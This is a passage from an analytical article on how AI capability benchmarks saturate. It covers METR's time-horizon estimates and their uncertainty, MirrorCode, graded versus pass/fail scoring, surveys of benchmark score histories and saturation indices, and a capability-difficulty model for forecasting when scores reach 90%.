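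METR first measures how long the tasks take people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete them as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that one person finishes in one hour and another in four counts as a two-hour task. When METR has no reliable human times, it uses estimates.

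It then runs a model on all the tasks and fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the successes and failures. The curve uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from four to eight. The probability p that the model completes a task of length t can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

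GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes when it came out, and tdo quotes an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These figures imply that b is about 0.8. The curve then predicts that GPT-5 completes 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. Such a gentle slope makes the horizon hard to locate precisely because success rates at neighbouring lengths differ so little.

The percentages are averages over tasks of very uneven difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long an agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people new to the project, so an engineer who already knows the code would often need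 less time.

METR's first data, from March 2025, showed the horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months since 2019. This regularity attracted forecasters to the method, because a percentage score has to flatten near 100% but a horizon can keep doubling as long as testers can find longer tasks.

### Why the estimate fails at the top

METR's task suite ran short of longer tasks within about a year. Version 1.1, which METR released in early 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take humans eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. The table shows five models' estimates on this version, in hours of human work. The first four come from METR, and the last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

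| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper bound divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.8 | 1.8 |
| o3 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.4 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 2.0 to 8.0 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12.2 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 | 5.3 to 66 | 5.5 |

A task is most useful for locating an AI's horizon when the AI has a 50% chance of completing it. In the logistic model, the information from one task is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.02 at 98%, so a task that the AI almost always completes gives about a thirteenth as much information as one it completes half the time. By the time of Opus 4.6, most of the 228 tasks were far too easy to help.

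By a rough calculation, too few useful tasks were left to estimate a model's horizon precisely. Even if a model had a 50% chance of completing each of the 31 long tasks, its curve were as steep as GPT-5's, and each task gave one independent result, the 95% interval would run from less than half the estimated horizon to more than twice it. Narrowing it to about 20% either way would take roughly 700 such tasks.

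The upper bound on a model's time horizon is also less certain than the lower bound. Many successes on long tasks show that the horizon is at least several hours, but only failures on longer tasks can show its upper limit. Cotra described the suite as nearly saturated in March 2026. On May 8, 14 months after the first horizons appeared, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and attached a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A saturated suite can still support a lower bound, but showing that a model can't do long tasks requires an upper bound.

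New tasks also change the measured trend. When METR re-estimated its models' time horizons for version 1.1, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Horizons fell for older models and rose for recent ones, with GPT-5's rising by 55% to the 3.6 hours in the table. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

Errors in the human times matter less for the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that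 multiplies every task length by the same amount scales all horizons equally, so it does not change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and could distort the trend.

Doublings of the time horizon also may not be equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used data from 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate, rather than assuming, how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extends the trend from the earlier range may be mistaking fast progress on an easy stretch for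 the normal rate.

### METR's update of November 2026

On November 20, 2026, METR published results on a new suite of tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in version 1.1. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

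Version 1.1's interval for Opus 4.6 included 40 hours, about a working week, so its results could not rule out that the model had reached that level in February. The new suite raises the limit, but Faisal reports that most of its human times are estimates, a weakness that mainly affected the long tasks in version 1.1.

At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a suite that is reliable for tasks of up to 160 hours stays useful for about a year longer than one that is reliable only up to 16 hours. The tenfold increase in task length covers about 3.3 more doublings.

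METR also added a few tasks that require judgment and whose results no program can check. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Faisal adds that METR rated the work of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on the design task as "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". A borderline pass doesn't mean the work was useful, but models closed most of the gap on this one task within a year.

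Models still have room to improve on tasks like these, but there are too few such tasks to show how quickly models are improving. Adding more is slow because people must grade each result, and they may disagree. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that tasks requiring judgment are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". In the same article, computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short.

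Models may also fail at ordinary work much shorter than the tasks they complete in METR's suite. Faisal cites the author and investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate horizons on real tasks. At 80% reliability, his estimates were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI after an adjustment. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were roughly 5 and 11 hours, or 33 and 41 times longer. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier ones. A suite of clean tasks can therefore saturate long before models become reliable at the work it is meant to represent.

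### MirrorCode

Epoch AI and METR built MirrorCode to produce very long tasks with a single method. The model must rebuild an existing command-line program so that the copy behaves exactly like the original. It gets the documentation and a working version that it can run any number of times, but not the source code. In principle, the designers can make the benchmark harder just by choosing bigger programs, from ten-line utilities to projects like the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines. When they were interviewed on Epoch AI's podcast, the largest programs they had prepared, including Apple's programming language Pkl, had about 100,000 lines.

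Tom Adamczewski, the benchmark's main engineer, had expected it to be really hard for AI, but models saturated many of the early tasks before its release. The hardest task they could definitely complete was rebuilding a converter for CommonMark, a precise definition of a simple text format. The original converter has about 16,000 lines of C. Adamczewski guesses that an experienced engineer without AI would need several weeks to rebuild it, but he calls this guess extremely speculative, and nobody has timed a person on the task.

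On the largest programs, models made substantial progress but did not finish, even with up to a billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Adamczewski's best guess was that they would finish with more tokens. If so, the remaining room for improvement depended on the testers' budget. This is true to some extent of any agent benchmark, so a saturation date means little unless the budget is also stated.

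MirrorCode saturated so quickly partly because its tasks are easy to check. A model can compare its copy with the original at any point and work on the remaining differences. It can continue far past the limit of its context window by replacing older text with a summary. Benchmark designers like tasks that a program can grade because human graders are slow and expensive, but when a program can grade a task exactly, a model can often find its own mistakes.

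To account for lead time, Greg Burnham says a team should first release a few tasks from the hard end of the planned range and move on to another project if models solve them. Burnham also thinks a benchmark that is saturated on release is worth having, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number.

### Pass/fail grading and graded credit

Most agent benchmarks score each run only as pass or fail. Dong and colleagues argue that this scoring causes much of the benchmarks' apparent saturation, and they tested the idea by re-scoring published runs from eight benchmarks.

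Agents are hard to rank partly because pass/fail results from a few hundred tasks contain too little information, and some of the results are wrong. Neighbours in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified are at most 1.4 points apart, while the share of wrong solutions that the tests accept varies between agents by about two points. When Dong and colleagues applied stricter tests, the leading tier among the top 30 shrank from 23 agents to five, but the order within the list remained uncertain. The correction reversed 8 of 18 neighbouring pairs, about as many as deleting the same share of passes at random.

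Pass/fail grading also doesn't record how far an agent exceeds the pass mark. The database task in Terminal-Bench measures how long the query takes, compares that with a limit and discards the time, so an agent whose query barely meets the limit gets the same score as one whose query runs ten times faster.

Graded credit keeps the measured quantity. Each task has a baseline, such as the speed of the original program, and a reference, such as the speed that an expert achieved. If J is the agent's result, its score is

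s = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base).

The score is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the reference. Dong and colleagues raise negative scores to 0, cap scores at 3 and give 0 to any run that fails the basic validity test. If an expert made a program twice as fast, a 1.4-fold speedup by an agent scores about 0.5, a fourfold speedup scores 2 and an eightfold speedup scores 3. On a pass/fail test that required matching the expert's speed, the first would fail and the other two would pass.

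Only a logarithm makes the score independent of the unit of measurement and also lets successive improvements add up, so that doubling the speed twice earns twice the credit of doubling it once. The logarithm also stops a few tasks from dominating the average. On ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests with no perfect answer, 5% of the tasks supplied 79% of the total score on a linear scale but 11% on a logarithmic one. The cap is a convention that keeps modest results from earning enormous credit on tasks where the expert barely improved on the baseline.

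The table shows how many tiers the top models form on four benchmarks when the same runs receive pass/fail marks and graded credit.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Runs that beat the reference | Tiers, pass/fail | Tiers, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | contest performance | 47.8% | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune | speed of numerical programs | 70.6% | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | speed of existing software | 36.3% | 4 | 4 |
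| MLE-bench | machine-learning contests | 10.8% | 4 | 3 |

Graded credit helped most on ALE-Bench, where five models passed 39 of 40 problems with the median human contestant as the reference. All the useful information there came from how far agents exceeded the reference, and partial credit below it did not help. Graded credit made no difference on SWE-fficiency and was slightly worse than pass/fail marking on MLE-bench, where those marks already separated the models and a few extreme results added noise.

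Graded scores can also rank models poorly if testers average them in the wrong way. SWE-fficiency's official score is continuous, but it uses a harmonic mean, which failed tasks dominate. That score put all seven models in one tier, while pass/fail marks on the same runs separated them into four tiers.

### Whether graded credit makes a benchmark last longer

People usually respond to a saturated benchmark by making it harder. Dong and colleagues tried this on ALE-Bench by raising the pass mark from the median contestant's result to the contest winner's. The top ten models released after 2025 then split into two tiers, but 89% of the earlier models scored zero on every problem. A pass mark chosen to separate the earlier models as well as possible put those top ten models in a single tier. Raising the mark shifted the range in which the test could rank models but did not widen it. New versions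 of a benchmark also add new tasks in practice, which this experiment did not test.

Graded credit extended ALE-Bench's lifetime, if that lifetime ends when the benchmark can no longer rank the best models. With the same 40 problems and the same rule, graded credit separated the earlier top ten into two tiers and the later top ten into three, while pass/fail marks against the median contestant left each group in one tier. As a pass/fail test, ALE-Bench would have stopped ranking the leaders by the end of 2025. Graded credit kept it useful for models released in 2026.

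Graded credit does not lengthen the benchmark's lifetime by other criteria, such as when models passed the median contestant. The experiment also does not show when the graded version will saturate. Some graded quantities, such as query speed, have a natural limit, and models that all approach it will tie again. The evidence over time comes from a single benchmark, and Dong and colleagues had to reconstruct the release dates of 63 of the 95 later models. Among the 32 with verifiable dates, graded credit still separated the models into three tiers, while pass/fail marks put them all in one.

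Dong and colleagues' new runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0 give weaker support. They ran four models three times on each of 13 tasks, changing the tests only to print the measured quantity. Pass/fail scores could not separate three of the models. On one task all three passed every time, but Claude Opus 5 had a median speedup of 10.9x, while the other two had 1.3x, about the same as the reference solution. Pass/fail scoring discarded a lot of information on individual tasks, but over all 13 tasks graded credit separated only four of the six pairs of models, compared with three for pass/fail. The extra pair could no longer be separated when Dong and colleagues looked only at passing runs.

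Most agent tasks don't have such a quantity to grade. Dong and colleagues found that 18 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tests had one, but none of the 60 tasks they sampled from SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld-Verified (30 from each) did. A bug fix, for example, either works or doesn't. Designers would have to rewrite such tasks around something measurable, as in SWE-fficiency, where the task is to make software faster, and the rewritten tasks would test a different skill.

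Cost can be measured for any task, and it varies widely among agents with similar scores. Four of the tied Terminal-Bench leaders had median costs between $0.44 and $2.47 per run. These differences can help a buyer choose between agents, but when the agents share a scaffold, they mostly reflect the model's price and how much text it produces. Dong and colleagues therefore report cost separately. When they combined cost with quality on ALE-Bench, the ranking of the later models conflicted with their human contest ratings.

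Fixed baselines and references can also extend a record of progress after the tasks change. Dong and colleagues split ALE-Bench into an older half and a harder new half, and re-ran only three reference agents to put both on one scale. The results came within one to three points of the accuracy of re-running every old model. A forecaster could follow one series of scores across several versions of a benchmark this way, even if each version saturates within a year.

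## Surveys of many benchmarks at once

ImageNet, MMLU and SWE-bench Verified all became famous, so their histories may not be typical. Surveys of dozens or thousands of benchmarks give less detail on each one, but they can show which patterns are common and whether benchmarks with features such as a private test set saturate more slowly.

### The shapes of 1,079 score histories

Ott and colleagues conducted the first large survey, using data they exported in July 2022 from Papers With Code, a public database of results from AI papers. The data included 3,765 benchmarks covering 947 tasks, such as image classification and question answering. To study the shape of progress, they kept only series of results with at least five record scores over at least a year. Some benchmarks use several measures of performance, so this left 1,079 series from 654 benchmarks.

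To make the series comparable, they carried each record forward until the next one, rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, and resampled every series to the same length. They then sorted the curves by shape using a self-organizing map, a simple kind of neural network. The map starts with a few random template curves. At each step, the program takes a real curve, finds the closest template and moves that template slightly towards the curve. After 50,000 steps, the templates resemble common shapes in the data, and each real curve goes into the group of its nearest template.

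Of the 1,079 series, 460 (43%) rose fairly steadily, 378 (35%) rose early and then flattened, and 241 (22%) stayed nearly flat before a late jump.

The late jumps make it hard to extrapolate from past scores. Suppose a benchmark's yearly best scores are 50%, 54%, 55% and 55%. Rescaled, they become 0, 0.8, 1 and 1, which looks like an early plateau. If a new method then scores 90%, the first four values shrink to 0, 0.1, 0.125 and 0.125, which looks like a long flat stretch before a late jump. The shape is therefore clear only afterwards, and some of the 378 plateaus may have ended in jumps after July 2022.

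Jumps on different benchmarks can also share a cause. In language processing, the largest relative gains clustered slightly around 2018 and 2019, when pretrained models such as BERT arrived. The vision benchmarks had no such simple pattern. If one new method can raise scores on many benchmarks at once, the 1,079 series contain far fewer independent examples of when a jump happens. The survey shows that late jumps are common, but forecasters can't use it to predict when the next one will come.

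The survey can't provide lifetimes in months either, because the rescaling removes the level of the scores and the length of the series. A benchmark that flattened at 60% after three months can have the same rescaled curve as one that flattened at 99% after three years.

Missing results may have distorted some of the shapes, because a steady climb can look like a plateau followed by a jump if the database lacks the intermediate records. Ott and colleagues checked a sample of 365 papers connected with 20 random benchmarks and found 14 that reported record scores. From this they estimated that the database held about a third of all papers with records. With only 14 such papers, the true share could plausibly be from a fifth to three fifths.

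Ott and colleagues recommend building benchmarks from several smaller ones that test different tasks, partly to make them last longer. Their evidence is a comparison of 20 of the most used and 20 of the least used datasets among those that first had results in 2018. The popular datasets covered more kinds of task and more often had their own leaderboard (35% against none), but the comparison did not measure how long either group lasted.

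### A snapshot of 60 language benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues studied far fewer benchmarks but recorded much more about each. They found 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 documents that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept widely used text benchmarks with clear scoring and good leaderboard data, then added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. For each of the final 60, a team of 23 researchers recorded properties such as the release date, the number of questions, who wrote them and whether the answers were public.

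They scored each benchmark with a saturation index based on the gap between the best and fifth-best models:

index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / m ).

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores, SE is the standard error of their difference, and m is the effective number of questions. If the models tie, R is 0 and the index is 1. A gap of one standard error gives an index of 0.37, and a gap of two gives 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues call values from 0.01 to 0.3 low, from 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, from 0.7 to 0.9 high, and 0.9 or above very high. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high.

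These labels depend heavily on m. The usual formula would set m to n, the number of questions, but Akhtar and colleagues use √n so that the size of the test does not dominate the index. Suppose the best model scores 94% and the fifth-best 91% on a test of 198 questions. With m = √198 ≈ 14.07, the standard error is √(0.1383/14.07), or 9.9 percentage points. R is then 3/9.9 = 0.30, and the index is 0.91, which is very high. With m = 198, the standard error falls to 2.6 points, R rises to 1.13, and the index drops to 0.28, which is low.

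In general, replacing √n with n raises the index to the power √n. The table shows the effect on five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues use as examples. LiveBench has regularly updated questions, MATH-500 is a sample of the MATH problems, LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth, in points | Index with √n | Index with n |
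|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 (high) | below 0.001 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 (moderate) | below 0.001 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 (low) | below 0.001 (very low) |

Neither the full n nor its square root is quite right. The full n is appropriate only if every question is independent and all models took the test under the same conditions. Miller found that related questions on DROP tripled the standard error, which is like dividing the number of questions by nine. Taking the square root is a larger correction for a 1,000-question test, since it divides the number of questions by 32. It also makes the usual significance test very insensitive. On the 198-question test with a leader at 94%, the fifth-best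 model would have to score below about 66% to count as worse, compared with about 88% using the full n.

The labels also don't reliably show whether models are tied. In the worked example, the gap is less than 1.96 standard errors with either value of m, so the models count as tied under the significance test even when the index label is low saturation.

When Akhtar and colleagues tried other settings for the index, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% to 48% kept the same label. Comparisons between groups of benchmarks are therefore more reliable than the headline figure of 29 out of 60.

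The leaderboards also introduce errors. Akhtar and colleagues caution that leaderboards test models in different ways and that many lack recent models. For GPQA Diamond, they list a score of 83.4% for Claude 4.5, but Inspect Evals got 71.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If these are the same model, the setup changed the score by nearly 12 points, more than twice the 4.8-point gap between first and fifth place in their list. Their example entry also lists 564 questions for the benchmark instead of 198. Correcting this raises the index from about 0.80 to 0.88, which is still high.

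### Age and test size

Akhtar and colleagues tested six hypotheses about what makes benchmarks saturate faster. Where they compared two groups of benchmarks, the table gives the number in each.

| Expected to saturate faster | Compared with | Benchmarks | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public test sets | private ones | 56 and 4 | no clear difference |
| English-only tests | multilingual ones | 44 and 16 | more saturated, but also 16 months older on average |
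| Synthetic or partly synthetic tests | human-written ones | – | fully synthetic tests less saturated so far, but recent |
| Fixed answer choices | open-ended answers | 28 and 31 | no clear difference |
| Older, more popular tests | newer, less used ones | – | weak trend with age, none with popularity after adjusting for age |
| Tests built from templates | free-form ones | 14 and 46 | no significant difference |

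Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% had a high or very high index, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. This trend was not statistically significant on its own. With 60 benchmarks in three age groups of about 20 each, the standard error of a difference between two shares would be about 16 percentage points, larger than the observed difference of 12.

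Benchmarks with more citations were more saturated, but the correlation was weak after adjusting for age (0.22, p = 0.12). The number of developers' reports that used a benchmark was almost unrelated to its saturation index. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that saturation depends on cumulative exposure, meaning that the longer a benchmark has been around, the more developers have optimized for it and the more likely its questions are to appear in training data.

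However, general progress would produce the same trend. Models have had more time to improve since an older benchmark's release, whether or not anyone trained for it. Its questions are also often easier, because it was written when models were weaker. The survey can't separate these explanations because all its data come from a single snapshot, in which a benchmark's age fixes its release year.

Larger tests had a lower index, partly because the formula depends on the number of questions. With scores of 94% and 91%, a 198-question test has an index of 0.91. The same two scores would give 0.72 on a test of 2,500 questions and 0.46 on one the size of MMLU. Adding questions therefore helps to rank models, but the lower index is not evidence that scores on larger tests take longer to reach the ceiling.

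When Akhtar and colleagues put all the properties into one regression model, age and test size had the most consistent effects. The model accounted for 88% of the variation in the index, which is surprisingly high given how weak most of the separate comparisons were. But that figure measures the model's fit to the 60 benchmarks it was fitted to, and a model with many properties and interactions can fit a small sample well without predicting new cases. Test size also partly determines the index itself.

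### Private test sets, answer formats and curation

In their June 2026 summary, Akhtar and colleagues list private test sets among the measures that do not prevent saturation. The evidence for this is thin, because only four of the 60 benchmarks in the final version were private, down from eight in the February preprint. Four benchmarks drawn at random from the 60 would have a 6.5% chance of including none of the 29 with a high saturation index. So even if none of the four private benchmarks had been saturated, a simple comparison of counts would not have reached the usual 5% threshold for significance. With eight private benchmarks, it could have reached that threshold only if at most one was saturated. Comparing the index values directly would be somewhat more sensitive, but with four private benchmarks it could still detect only a very large effect.

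The survey therefore doesn't show that private test sets make no difference. Their benefit is probably limited, since hiding the questions prevents models from memorizing them but doesn't stop general progress or training on similar tasks. FrontierMath Tier 4 was almost entirely private and still saturated within 14 months. Direct measurements of leaked answers are better evidence of how much privacy protects a score.

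The comparison of answer formats is stronger because the two groups were nearly equal in size and similar in age. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between multiple-choice and open-ended benchmarks, although many researchers expected multiple-choice tests to saturate faster because models can guess or eliminate options. Designers therefore can't count on open-ended answers to make a benchmark last longer. With about 30 benchmarks in each group, though, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

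Expert-written benchmarks had a lower index than crowdsourced ones of comparable age. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, remained unsaturated after years of use, but MATH-500, also expert-written, had a very high index. The crowdsourced benchmarks were generally older, so Akhtar and colleagues say only that expert design "may delay saturation". Experts also tend to write harder questions, so difficulty may matter more than who wrote them.

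Benchmarks with documented faults were more saturated than those without. The 40 with faults were also older, averaging 51.5 months compared with 30.9 months for the other 20. Models may exploit the faults, but researchers have had more time to find faults in older benchmarks, and newer ones may be better made.

### Ties below the ceiling

A high index can mean stagnation instead of saturation. LiveBench had the highest index in the table, with top scores of only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues cite the first version of ARC-AGI as a case of stagnation that later ended. A high index also did not mean that progress had stopped on GPQA Diamond, where the best score was 87.7% on their list and 96.3% on Artificial Analysis' list by October 2026.

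Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, reuses the index to argue that some tasks have a low ceiling. Majumdar defines the ceiling as

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the desired output before anyone sees the prompt X, and I(X; Y) is the part of that uncertainty that the prompt removes. An arithmetic problem fixes its answer, so R* is 1. A request for a short story leaves open what the reader would like, so R* is lower. Extra context can raise the ceiling if the missing information exists, such as a document the model needs, but not if the right answer depends on taste.

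The benchmarks partly fit this idea. All the mathematics benchmarks with a high index had nearly perfect top scores. Most writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, and all but one of the writing benchmarks had a high index. Natural Questions and QuAC, two older question-answering tests with ambiguous questions, also had a high index and top scores well below the maximum.

But stagnation, or a leaderboard that had stopped adding new models, would produce the same pattern. Checking the disputed answers would help tell these cases apart, as would asking several people to do the task and measuring how often they agree.

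### Measuring headroom separately

In *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure a benchmark's headroom separately from how well it distinguishes between models. They collected 416 candidate benchmarks from technical reports on 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. They kept 158, leaving out any with scores for fewer than three models.

Their headroom score is mostly the average distance between the models' scores and 100%, weighted toward stronger models. A fifth of it comes from extending the trend in the average score by 30 days. Humanity's Last Exam had a headroom score of 0.63, while AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, had 0.12 and GSM8K had 0.09. The headroom score distinguishes benchmarks with room left from those nearly exhausted, but a 30-day projection is too short for planning a test that will take a year to build.

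The overall health index is less useful for this purpose because it also rises with a benchmark's popularity. AIME 2025 came 16th of 158 despite having little headroom, partly because 61 models had reported scores on it. The measure of how well a benchmark separates models is also flawed, because its threshold shrinks when scores bunch together. It counts two models as different if their scores differ by more than 2% of the benchmark's score range. On HumanEval, which had scores from only four models, every pair counted as different.

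### From a snapshot to a lifetime

Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. The survey by Akhtar and colleagues seems to offer a way to check this, since 43% of benchmarks released in the previous two years already had a high index. If benchmarks from every year had the same mix of lifetimes, the share saturated at each age would show how long they last.

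Among benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated. If 43% saturated within two years and the rest continued at the same pace, the share after five years would be about 75%. Chance could explain part of the shortfall. Newer benchmarks may also saturate faster than older ones did, and old benchmarks that still separate models may be more likely to stay in use and enter the sample. Some benchmarks may also have once had a high index that fell when better models pulled ahead.

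Repeated snapshots would help separate these explanations. Researchers could then compare benchmarks of the same age in different years and see how often new gains follow a high index. Akhtar and colleagues recommend collecting leaderboard data over time for this reason.

For now, a planner can use the 43% as a rough starting estimate of the chance that the top models will be closely bunched on a new text benchmark within two years of its release. The estimate applies only if the benchmark becomes widely used, because the sample mostly left out benchmarks that few developers adopted. It also relies on a generous definition of a tie, which comes from using √n. The survey gives little reason to lower the estimate for tests that are private or have open-ended answers.

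Adjusting for the best score at release might be more useful. Akhtar and colleagues recorded this score for their benchmarks but did not include it in their regression. Adding it would show whether older benchmarks are more saturated because of their age or because they started out easier.

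## Models that predict when a benchmark will saturate

To use a benchmark's score at release to predict when it will saturate, a forecaster needs a rule for how scores rise as AI models improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, proposes one. It puts AI models and benchmarks on a single scale, and a model's expected score depends on how far its capability is above or below the benchmark's difficulty.

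### Capability, difficulty and slope

The rule is

score = σ( a(C − D) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is its slope. The function σ turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the score is 50%. If a is 4, a model half a unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit above it scores 98%.

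The slope *a* depends on how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a model that can do one can do most of the others, so *a* is large and a small gain in capability takes the score from near zero to near 100%. If the tasks range from easy to very hard, *a* is small and the score climbs slowly.

Exam boards use a similar method, item response theory, to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of each question. Ho and colleagues work with average scores on whole benchmarks because results on individual questions are often unavailable. Their data contain 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks, so that models with no benchmark in common are still connected through other models' scores. They then estimate the capabilities, difficulties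 and slopes together using a least-squares fit.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. The fit uses no dates, yet the capability of the best models rose in roughly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Like METR's time horizon, this scale has no upper limit, so a forecaster can extend the line into the future.

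### The time from 10% to 90%

A short derivation turns this rule into a lifetime, if capability grows by a constant amount g each year. The inverse of σ is the log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), where s is the score. At a score of 10% the log-odds are −2.197, and at 90% they are +2.197, so a(C − D) has to rise by 4.39. It rises by a·g each year, which gives

time from 10% to 90% = 4.39 / (a·g).

With an illustrative slope of 4, this is 2.0 years at g = 0.55 and 1.0 year at g = 1.1. Ho and colleagues' interval for growth alone gives a range of 1.6 to 2.4 years for the first figure.

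For a benchmark that starts at some other score s₀, the time to reach 90% is (2.197 − ln(s₀/(1 − s₀))) / (a·g). The table gives this time in years.

| Best score at release | a = 4, g = 0.55 | a = 4, g = 1.1 | a = 2, g = 0.55 | a = 2, g = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 2% | 2.8 | 1.4 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| 0.1% | 4.1 | 2.1 | 8.3 | 4.1 |

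The model represents optimization pressure through g. General progress raises g for every benchmark, while training aimed at one benchmark acts like a higher g for that benchmark alone. A wider range of tasks lowers the parameter a, which makes the whole rise in scores more gradual. Greater initial difficulty delays the rise without changing its steepness, so at g = 0.55, a benchmark that is 0.55 units harder reaches each score one year later.

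Making a benchmark harder delays saturation less than one might expect. With a slope of 4 and growth of 0.55, the best model's odds of success multiply by nine each year, so halving a low starting score, say from 2% to 1%, delays saturation by less than four months. Halving the slope doubles the time to saturation, whatever the starting score, but a designer can't directly choose the slope. It depends on how hard the tasks are for AI models, which the designer may know little about in advance.

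Ho and colleagues also estimate how much of g comes from larger training runs. They compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, where the training method stayed the same, and found that capability rises by about 0.17 units when training compute grows 2.7-fold. Better methods added about 0.30 units a year. The remaining 0.25 units of yearly growth would correspond to training compute growing about 4.5-fold a year. If compute stopped growing and methods kept improving at this rate, the rise from 10% to 90% on a benchmark with a slope of 4 would take 3.7 years. This estimate is rough because Ho and colleagues put the contribution of better methods anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year.

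### What past scores imply about the slope

Scores on a single benchmark determine only the product a·g, because a steeper benchmark and faster progress affect the scores in the same way. Doubling g cancels halving a, so the first and last columns of figures in the table are identical.

A benchmark's best score at release and the date when a model reached 90% give a rough value for a·g, the slope times the growth rate. This value is about 0.8 a year for SuperGLUE and MMLU, 1.3 to 1.4 for MATH, GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, and 4.4 to 5.6 for FrontierMath Tier 4. If the growth rate g is 0.55, the slopes are about 1.5, 2.5 and 8 to 10, respectively.

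Tier 4 may have been that steep, since its 50 problems were all meant to be extremely hard. But if capability was growing twice as fast by then, a slope of 4 to 5 would explain the same scores. Epoch's corrections to the problems also account for some of the rise. A forecaster needs scores from many benchmarks to tell these explanations apart.

Fitting the formula to the best scores on Humanity's Last Exam at release and in April 2026 gives an a·g of about 1.4. At that pace, the best score would reach 90% around the start of 2028. This is close to the straight-line estimate of late 2027 because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight. If the pace doubled in April 2026, the date would move to early 2027.

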